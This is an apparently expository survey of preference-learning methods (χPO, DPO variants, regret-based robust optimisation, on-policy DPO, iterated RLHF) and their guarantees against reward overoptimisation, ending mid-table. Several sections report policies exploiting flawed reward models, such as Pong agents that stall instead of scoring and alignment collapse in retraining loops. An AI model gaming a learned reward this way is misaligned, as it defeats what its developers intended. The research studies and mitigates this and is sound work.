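$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z^w)-\beta\phi(z^l)\big)\big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

with $z^w$ and $z^l$ for the density ratios of the preferred and the other response. Replacing the link function $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ is almost the only change to DPO. (The full algorithm also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to twice the range of possible rewards.)

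The KL term has to stay, although its weight can be small. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for the reward then fails for those responses. The KL term prevents this because the slope of $\log z$ becomes infinite at zero.

Because of the extra $z$, raising a density ratio from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about $9{,}002\beta$ to the reward that χPO infers from the policy, compared with $2.3\beta$ for DPO. At large ratios, a given reward gap therefore justifies a much smaller increase in the ratio under χPO. In the example of the rare response with a mistaken advantage of 1, the χPO policy produces that response about 18 times as often as the reference policy does, or roughly once in 55,000 samples. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal density ratio is at most of order $1+R/\beta$ under χPO and can reach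 the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, $1+R/\beta$ is 21 and $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 485 million.

The stronger penalty limits improvement when the data are good. In the South African example, DPO with $\beta=0.5$ raised the probability of the better answer from 20% to 80%, while χPO with the same $\beta$ raises it only to 45%. χPO also reaches 80% if $\beta$ is lowered to 0.21, so for a well-covered answer the two methods differ mainly in how $\beta$ should be set.

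### How the penalty implements pessimism

By the earlier bound, a reward model with a root-mean-square training error of $\varepsilon$ overestimates a policy's reward by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so a pessimistic learner needs a margin of about that size. The chi-squared penalty grows with $C^\pi$ itself, so beyond some point it always exceeds the possible error:

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}-\frac{\beta}{2}(C^\pi-1)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2}$$

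The right side does not depend on the policy. No such limit exists for the KL penalty, because $C^\pi$ can be huge while the KL divergence stays at 1.06. χPO never fits a separate reward model, but Huang and colleagues prove that its policy is optimal under the full penalised objective for the reward that the policy implies, so the argument applies to χPO too.

They illustrate the effect with a new problem that has one prompt, $n$ comparisons and four answers. Half the time, the reference policy gives a standard answer with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability $1/(2n)$. The learner knows that one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. The fourth answer is worthless and has the remaining probability.

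With $n=1{,}000$, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare answer. The likelihood is then the same for both possibilities, so the learner may choose the wrong one. The table shows what happens if it does.

| | DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | DPO, $\beta=0.145$ | χPO, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the standard answer | 4% | 94% | 99% |
| Probability of the worthless rare answer | 96% | 3% | 0.5% |
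| Regret against the standard answer | 0.48 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

With a $\beta$ of 0.145, which is about the best possible for DPO here, DPO's regret is still ten times as high as χPO's. A larger $\beta$ also makes the learner slow to act on small but real differences in reward. To show this, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the standard answer is only slightly better than the others. They prove that DPO's regret then falls no faster than $1/\log n$ for any choice of $\beta$, while χPO's falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, halving a quantity proportional to $1/\log n$ takes a million comparisons, while halving one proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ takes 4,000.

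So both explanations of overoptimisation are partly right. No method could identify the good rare answer from these data, so the regret against it comes from missing information. But the data cover the standard answer well, so doing worse than that answer is due to the method.

DPO training often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, a puzzling result that the example also reproduces. With $\beta=0.05$, probability moves to an answer that nobody compared, so every answer in the data becomes less likely, and the standard answer drops from 50% to 4%.

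### The guarantee

The main theorem for χPO assumes that

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$, and both responses in each pair come from the reference policy;
- the class $\Pi$ of policies that the model can represent contains the optimal policy under the penalised objective with the true reward;
- for every policy in the class, the implied rewards $\beta\phi(z)$ of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most $V$, where $V\ge R$.

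Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all comparison policies $\pi^*$ at once, the regret is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}$$

The first term is estimation error, carried over to the comparison policy. The second is the performance lost to caution, which grows with $\beta$. The third is the overoptimisation that the penalty fails to prevent, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparison policy, the bound is proportional to the first term. The only coefficient in the bound is that of $\pi^*$, so the guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. It requires neither a confidence set nor the assumption that rewards are linear.

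The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know. If they set $\beta$ without it, the bound contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. Matching a policy with a coefficient of 200 then requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as matching one with a coefficient of 2, rather than 100 times as many.

The factor $e^{2R}$ can also be large, rising from 7.4 at $R=1$ to about 22,000 at $R=5$. It arises because labels carry little information when reward gaps are large. A follow-up, *SquareχPO* (2025), adapts the method to corrupted labels and to labels that must stay private.

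### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarisation data, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with summaries from the dataset. The table shows average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
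| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the standard setup, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass over the data, χPO and DPO perform too similarly to tell apart. χPO tolerates bad settings better. With a tenth of the usual penalty, DPO collapses, while χPO loses only a few points. However, χPO still loses eight points when trained for four passes at $\beta=0.05$.

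Most of the models behind these numbers used a modified link function instead of $z+\log z$. Very large density ratios made training unstable, so the researchers used a clipped version of $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$ and searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Their reported settings imply that only the run with $\beta=0.05$ and two passes used the original link. The others used $\alpha=1/4$, which turns a density ratio of 100,000 into about 18. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for the chi-squared penalty in particular. χPO also had more tuning than DPO, which has no equivalent of $\alpha$ or $\gamma$.

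In the two-pass runs, DPO did best after about half a pass, so a developer might use DPO and stop early. But it is hard to know when to stop without a judge like GPT-4o. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a model trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data kept getting more accurate on held-out comparisons while its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell.

### Adding a supervised loss instead

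Another way to keep DPO near the data is to also train the model to imitate good responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which $a$ is preferred to $b$. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$, and reducing $\pi(b)$ to zero minimises it. The split of the remaining probability between $a$ and $c$ doesn't affect the loss, so a policy that gives $c$, the worst response, half the time still minimises it. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss moves all the probability to $a$.

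The general method comes from a game against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but pays for fitting the data badly:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\}$$

Here $L(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ plays the same role as the reference vector $v$ in Zhu and colleagues' method.

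This game is hard to solve directly. If one may swap the maximum and the minimum, the best policy for each reward function has the closed form that DPO uses, and substituting it gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on responses from the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset for this. Changing $\beta$ in DPO alters the size of the update from each comparison, while adding the supervised loss also changes the update's direction.

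For the original game, they prove that if the true reward is in the class and rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then with suitable $\eta$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, regret is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(\tilde C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $\iota$ measures the size of the reward class. The coefficient $\tilde C$ is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, between the error in comparing $\pi^*$ with the baseline and the root-mean-square error on labelled pairs. This is again single-policy coverage. It can even hold when the density ratio is infinite, because it counts only errors that the reward class allows, which is an advantage over the theorem for χPO.

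The guarantee applies to the practical loss only if the swap is valid. To ensure this, Liu and colleagues assume that the class of reward functions has a property close to convexity, which holds, for example, if the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear rewards have this property. Huang and colleagues object that the reward functions a neural network can represent generally do not, and they prove that the supervised loss can then fail.

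Their counterexample is the problem with two rare answers. If the class contains only the two original reward functions, both of the corresponding policies imitate the data equally well, so the supervised loss cannot separate them and the learner may pick the wrong one. If the class also contained their average, which scores both rare answers 0.5, the combined loss would select it. With 1,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.05$, the resulting policy would give the standard answer 99.8% of the time. The counterexample proves that the guarantee needs a condition of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how often the method fails in a large network, because such a network can often approximate the average of two functions.

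In practice, the supervised loss helps a little. Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons, differences that could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B and found that the same measure rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the unadjusted win rate did not change.

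### What the guarantees do not cover

Under a single-policy guarantee, the learned policy is about as good as the best policy the data cover. If all the covered responses are poor, the learned policy may be poor too. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) argues that even DPO's weaker penalty is too conservative when the policy that generated the data was bad. A stronger penalty would make this problem worse.

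The theorem for χPO also requires that the reference policy generated the compared responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this condition often fails. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from many models, including GPT-4, and developers who train a smaller model on them cannot compute GPT-4's probabilities. The density ratio in the loss then measures distance from a distribution that did not generate the data.

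Their alternative, PEPO, splits the comparisons into parts and trains a slightly more cautious version of DPO on each. It then adjusts the resulting policies to a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns. A response that only one policy favours, perhaps because of a few lucky labels, therefore stays rare. PEPO improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of the data distribution, but Barla and colleagues prove it only for a finite list of prompts and responses that the learner treats separately.

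A more basic limit is that the Bradley-Terry model gives each response one number, and so assumes that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Real preferences can be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In that case, a common goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find such a policy, however many comparisons there are.

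A simple case shows why. People compare A with B and split evenly, and nobody compares either with C. In one possible world, A beats C 70% of the time and C always beats B, so A is unbeaten. In the other world, A and B swap roles. The data cover A and B well but are the same in both worlds. Whatever mixture of the three the learner chooses, some response beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the worlds. This could not happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because an even split means A and B have the same reward and must do equally well against C.

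For general preferences, Huang and colleagues propose a repeated version of χPO in which the policy competes against earlier versions of itself. Its guarantee requires that, for every policy, the data cover some nearly best reply. This condition is stronger than single-policy coverage but weaker than coverage of every policy.

### Guarding against regret instead of low reward

Pessimism can also be too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two ways to allow for errors in a reward model. Both consider every reward function within some distance of the learned one. For a single prompt, the errors over all responses may add up to at most $\delta$. Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest expected reward over this set, which equals

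$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

The penalty depends only on the probability of the most likely response and ignores how well that response scored. The alternative minimises the largest regret, which means the gap to the policy that would have been best under the same possible reward function:

$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

Here the dangerous responses are those with a high score and a low probability, because the learner would lose the most by passing them over.

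Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\delta=2$. Maximising the lowest reward gives each response a probability of one third, as if the reward model contained no information. Minimising the largest regret gives them probabilities of 58%, 33% and 8%. If the learned rewards are right, the expected reward is 0.50 with the first method and 0.75 with the second.

The solution gives each response below the top one a probability of $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more responses get nonzero probability.

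Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, minimising regret never yields a lower true reward than the standard approach. That condition rules out the errors that make pessimism necessary. If the true rewards in the example were 0, 0.5 and 1, which is within the allowed distance, the uniform policy would still get 0.50 and the regret-based policy only 0.25.

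Their coverage argument is more general. Suppose two policies each give a certain response 50% of the time, but it makes up only 1% of the data. An absolute measure of coverage penalises each policy for a density ratio of 50. But regret depends only on the difference between the policies, which is zero for this response. Comparing the policies this way no longer helps if some plausible reward function favours a policy that avoids the response.

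For language models, the method adds a bonus to the reward of sampled responses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B against a small reward model and used a larger one as the measure of true quality. The table gives each method's highest true score during training, as an improvement over the initial model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak true score |
|---|---|
| Regret-based, final version | 1.43 |
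| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret-based, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 |

Standard robust optimisation did worse than training without any protection, which supports the claim that guarding against the lowest reward can be too cautious. The case for the regret-based method is less certain, because its simpler version did not beat GRPO and the researchers tuned the method using the larger reward model, which developers working with real human preferences would not have.

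The comparison also leaves out both χPO and DPO with a supervised loss, so it does not show that their kind of pessimism is too cautious. The final version sets $\delta$ partly from the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time, this divergence is only 1.06, so $\delta$ would barely increase.

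## Collecting new comparisons from the policy being trained

χPO and its relatives make better use of a fixed set of comparisons, but they do so by keeping the policy close to the responses in that set. Developers can instead let the policy move and ask people about the responses it now writes.

### Pong agents that stopped trying to score

Researchers have collected new comparisons during training since human comparisons were first used with deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Their standard method started with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play and added more as the agent improved, up to 5,500. In one test they instead collected about 5,000 comparisons at the beginning and none afterwards. The labels came from the true game score,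 so they contained no human error.

In Pong, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not score any. They played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This is probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so its clips mostly show what to avoid.

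The experiment is old and averaged only three runs per game, but it still shows the difference between having too few labels and having labels that don't cover the agent's current play. The 5,000 labels were plenty to train an adequate reward model for the play they covered, but the agent soon played differently.

### Sampling without new labels

Sampling from the current policy can help even if nobody labels the samples. This is why, in Song and colleagues' result from the first section, RLHF with a reward model fitted to old comparisons needs only local coverage, while DPO needs global coverage, meaning coverage of every policy. For both methods, their regret bound is proportional to the reward error on the labelled distribution times the largest density ratio among the policies the data must cover.

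A simplified version of their counterexample has three responses. The reference policy gives A and B 50% each and never gives C. A and B are equally good, so the best policy under the penalised objective leaves them at 50% each. Now consider a policy that gives A and B 41% each and C 18%. With $\beta=0.05$, its implied reward for both A and B is

$$0.05\times\log(0.41/0.50)\approx-0.01$$

This is wrong by only 0.01 on every response in the data. The implied gap between A and B is exactly right, so the policy has the same DPO loss as the best policy. Yet it produces C 18% of the time, however bad C is, and its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

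DPO misses this because its loss contains the log density ratios of only the recorded responses, which do not include C. RLHF averages the log ratio over the policy's own responses, so any sample of C incurs a huge penalty. If learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the reference. The trained policy must score at least as high on the penalised objective as the reference, which has zero penalty and so scores at least $-R'$. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$.

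With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that limit is 40, but a KL divergence of only 1.06 was enough for a density ratio of 100,000 in the previous section, so local coverage can be nearly as hard to satisfy as global coverage. The infinite loss in their proof also requires a response with a reference probability of exactly zero. If C had a probability of one in a million, the KL penalty for the policy above would be only 0.10.

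Their experiments give more practical support, using a DPO loss with an added KL penalty estimated on unlabelled samples from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, the penalty raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. In the larger model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The method used no new labels, so the gain came from sampling alone. PPO still had higher win rates.

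### How each round improves the next round's data

New labels add information that a penalty cannot. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study the simplest way to collect them, on-policy DPO:

1. Draw two responses to each of $n$ prompts from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller which response in each pair is better.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on this batch alone to get the next policy.
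4. Repeat from step 1.

The loss uses the original reference policy in every round. Replacing that reference with the latest policy would weaken the KL penalty. In the South African example, each round would multiply the odds of the better answer by 16. Three rounds would take them from 1:4 to 1024:1, as if $\beta$ had been divided by three.

To see why the data improve, suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are of type T, while the target policy (the best policy under the penalised objective with the true reward) gives type T half the time. Only pairs with one response of each kind show how people value type T, and these make up about 2% of the first batch. If the first update raises type T to 20% of responses, such pairs make up 32% of the second batch, which makes the next update more accurate.

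The first batch must be large enough to start this process. If the first update happens to lower the frequency of type T to 0.1% instead, only about 0.2% of the next batch will be informative.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much responses to the same prompt vary in their features. Their coefficient is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every feature direction, the target's responses have at most $C$ times the variance of the sampled responses. A feature that marks type T has a variance of 0.0099 under the reference policy and 0.25 under the target, so $C$ is 25.3. Once type T makes up 20% of the sampled responses, $C$ falls to 1.6.

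They assume that a policy is determined by a parameter vector $\theta$, with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the parameters after $k$ rounds and those of the target, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient for any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Leaving out logarithms, the next round brings the distance down to at most

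$$r_{k+1}=\sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $A$ depends on the features and the range of rewards. Since $C(r)$ shrinks with $r$, a smaller error in one round means a smaller error in the next.

The table treats this bound as exact. It uses the largest possible value of $C(r)$, which is $e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3 and a batch size of $403A$.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
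|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

By the same formula, four batches drawn from the reference policy would reduce the distance to 0.5, and about 360 would reduce it to 0.053. The offline error keeps falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the coefficient stays at 403.

After the third round, on-policy training brings little further improvement. Coverage is nearly perfect by then, and the remaining error comes from the noise in a batch of this size. Larger batches would reduce that error, but more rounds would not.

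### How many comparisons this saves

Let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance and $C=C(R)$. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the reference policy's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. On-policy DPO needs about $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. The table leaves out constants and uses $R=3$ and $C=403$.

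| Target distance | Offline, $C/\varepsilon^2$ | On-policy, $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ | On-policy, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 1,400 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 4 million | 2,300 | 90,000 |
| 0.001 | 400 million | 3,200 | 9 million |

Kim and colleagues call the difference exponential because the factor that multiplies $C$ falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to a logarithm. The total number of comparisons falls less sharply. At a distance of 0.1, on-policy DPO needs about 29 times fewer comparisons. At smaller distances the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ dominates, so both methods need four times as many comparisons to halve the distance, and the ratio between their totals approaches $C/R^2$, or 45.

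The analysis also suggests how to divide labels between rounds. Shrinking the distance by a given factor takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C(r)/r^2$. In the example, this ratio is 45 at a distance of 3, 7 at a distance of 1 and 122 at a distance of 0.1. Early rounds need many labels because coverage is poor, and late rounds need many because the remaining errors are small, so developers could collect fewer labels in the middle rounds.

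These results assume that

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labeller reports them without bias;
- the features are fixed, and the policy class contains the target;
- the target's own responses vary in every feature direction;
- $C(r)$ grows with distance in a regular way, as $e^{2r}$ does;
- rewards have a limited range, because the constant otherwise grows exponentially with it.

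The constant also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of features, which is about 17 million for a model with 4,096 features. The theorem therefore explains why on-policy data help, but it can't be used to choose practical batch sizes.

### On-policy DPO on summaries and chat

Kim and colleagues' chat experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of DPO over fixed comparisons raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. On Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs soon levelled off and then got worse.

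In the summarisation test, both methods had the same number of training passes, but on-policy DPO received new labels in each round and so used five times as many as the other method. Part of its lead may therefore come from the extra labels. Another run with five times as many pairs from the initial policy would have separated this effect from that of on-policy sampling. Reward models supplied all the labels in both experiments, so the results also depend on how accurately those models labelled the new responses.

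### Choosing which responses to compare

Drawing pairs from the current policy is simple, but those pairs may not be the most informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and requested comparisons for the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, choosing from ten times as many candidates as they needed. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

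Kim and colleagues propose a method with a guarantee. It takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that developers compute from the features before training. This distribution builds on a G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. In the earlier problem with invented citations, the G-optimal design gives all four responses equal weight. Half of the resulting pairs differ in whether an answer contains an invented citation, so 10,000 comparisons include about 5,000 such pairs, compared with one in the original data.

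Two rounds are enough with this design. The fixed half of the first batch measures every feature direction, so the updated policy covers the target well. Comparing that policy's own responses in the second batch then provides the needed precision. With $d$ features, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on $C$.

This is hard to do for text, because computing the design means optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, and the design may require responses that no model would write. Kim and colleagues leave open how to reduce the computation for many prompts, and they test only on-policy sampling in their experiments.

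Best-of-$N$ data are easier to produce. A model generates $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best one, and developers pair it with either the worst response or a random other one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* shows that choosing $N$ involves a trade-off.

In the paper's simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random draw. If each response is rare, the fitted reward is then $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant, where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. The learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 60th is 0.41 for $N=2$ and 6.1 for $N=16$. A wider gap makes estimation error less likely to reverse the order.

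A larger $N$ also narrows the range of comparisons. When the rejected response is picked at random, both members of a pair come from the worse half of the model's output only if all $N$ responses do. That happens in 25% of pairs for $N=2$ and in 0.0015% for $N=16$, so with a large $N$ the reward model learns almost nothing about how bad responses compare with one another.

In a synthetic experiment, a large $N$ worked best with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The paper therefore recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint.

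This advice depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of $N$ responses by tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons; the paper's figure of about $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. With $N=16$, each pair takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs require 30,720, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N=2$. The larger $N$ saves effort only if people can pick the best of 16 responses in less than four times the time they need for two.

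The model that generates the responses also matters. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved most when the researchers increased the share of low-scoring responses and fell when they increased the share of high-scoring ones. Learning to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones seems to require many mediocre answers in between. An improving policy writes fewer poor answers for people to compare, so on-policy sampling may make this distinction harder to learn.

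### The first batch, the cost and the labeller

On-policy training can only amplify responses that the policy already gives. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the first batch needs about $C$ comparisons, as many as an offline method needs before it learns anything useful. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference optimisation as mainly reshaping what a model already does. New comparisons from the policy can therefore improve coverage of responses that the policy rarely gives, but usually not of responses that it never gives.

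Labels also cost money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Judging a long answer takes far longer than judging a 1.7-second clip, and on-policy training has to wait for new labels before each round. Reweighting old labels avoids the expense and the delay, but it doesn't add new comparisons.

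Many developers therefore use AI models as labellers. The guarantees then apply to the labeller's preferences, and Kim and colleagues note that the policy converges to these even if they differ from people's. *Ultra-DPO* makes the same point about online DPO, where on-policy sampling closes the coverage gap but the policy inherits the bias of the reward model that labels the pairs. If that reward model learned from old human comparisons, its labels contain no further information about what people want, and they may be unreliable on the new responses.

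The labeller may also need updating as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies using a small model to label data for a larger one. This works well on fixed datasets, but the researchers warn that online training may give worse results unless developers keep updating the labeller.

### Feedback loops in retraining

Retraining the reward model on new responses creates a loop, because the policy now determines the reward model's training data. In the earlier example of summaries with few, some or many details, the retrained reward model scores summaries higher for having less detail instead of more, so the policy moves back towards few details. The best summaries, which have some details, never get the highest score, even though every label is correct.

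Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse such loops as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. They show that if the policy's objective accounted for this response, it would include the learned reward plus a term for the policy's influence on the next reward model. Standard training omits this term. By the time retraining corrects the reward for an overestimated output, the policy may have moved to another, a failure they call alignment collapse.

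Their remedy adds an approximation of the missing term. For a reward model that learns from numerical scores, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)-\gamma\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla\hat r(x,y)\|^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\nabla\hat r$ is the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overestimated responses, especially those whose scores would change most in retraining. Since $r^*$ is unknown, a practical version uses the change in the reward model from its last update. If a response's score has just fallen, the earlier score was probably too high.

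Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another model to judge answers to 817 questions. The version that used the labeller's true preferences beat standard training on 440 questions, lost on 256 and tied on 121. The practical version won on 242, lost on 201 and tied on 374.

This is limited evidence that the loop causes harm in language models. The main comparison is with standard training rather than with the initial model, so it does not show that standard training made the answers worse. In addition, the labeller was a frozen copy of the initial model and preferred responses to which it assigned a high probability. The correction may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy near its starting point.

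The clearest evidence is a small simulation with known true rewards. Standard training ended far from the best policy when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from the latest 50 samples. Widening the layers to 256 units largely fixed this. Using the latest 500 samples instead did not reliably help, but keeping every sample brought the policy close to the best one.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) also found that keeping old comparisons helps. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation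 remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the initial model in each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that the reward model would give enough weight to new play. Discarding old labels saves computation and helps a reward model too small to fit all the data. A larger model can train on both old and new labels, learning to score new responses while still giving low scores to the kinds the policy has stopped producing.

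More data and larger reward models do not always stop the policy from cycling between responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated training with exact knowledge of people's preferences, which rules out labelling noise and a poor reward model as causes. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, and that the policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Against the policy's own responses, C wins 64% of comparisons, A 50% and B 36%, so training makes C more likely. Once C is common, B wins most often, and once B is common, A does.

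Chen and colleagues prove that such cycles can continue indefinitely if each update is large and most comparisons come from the latest policy. When preferences have a consistent order, the same settings can instead make the policy collapse onto very few responses. They also identify settings under which repeated training always converges.

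## Robot tasks where more comparisons did not correct the reward

New comparisons help most when they show something the old ones lacked. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested adding more comparisons from the same source. They trained simulated robots on up to 67 times as many comparisons, and in two tasks the robots still failed at least nine times out of ten.

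### Accurate reward models and failing robots

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. HalfCheetah is a running robot. Each task has a programmed true reward. The main experiments used it to label the comparisons, so those labels contained no human error.

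The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded it while replacing from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the runs varied widely in quality. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 runs produced 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. A small neural network learned a reward from these, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

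| Task | Held-out accuracy with 52,326 comparisons | Success with 780 | Success with 7,140 | Success with 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
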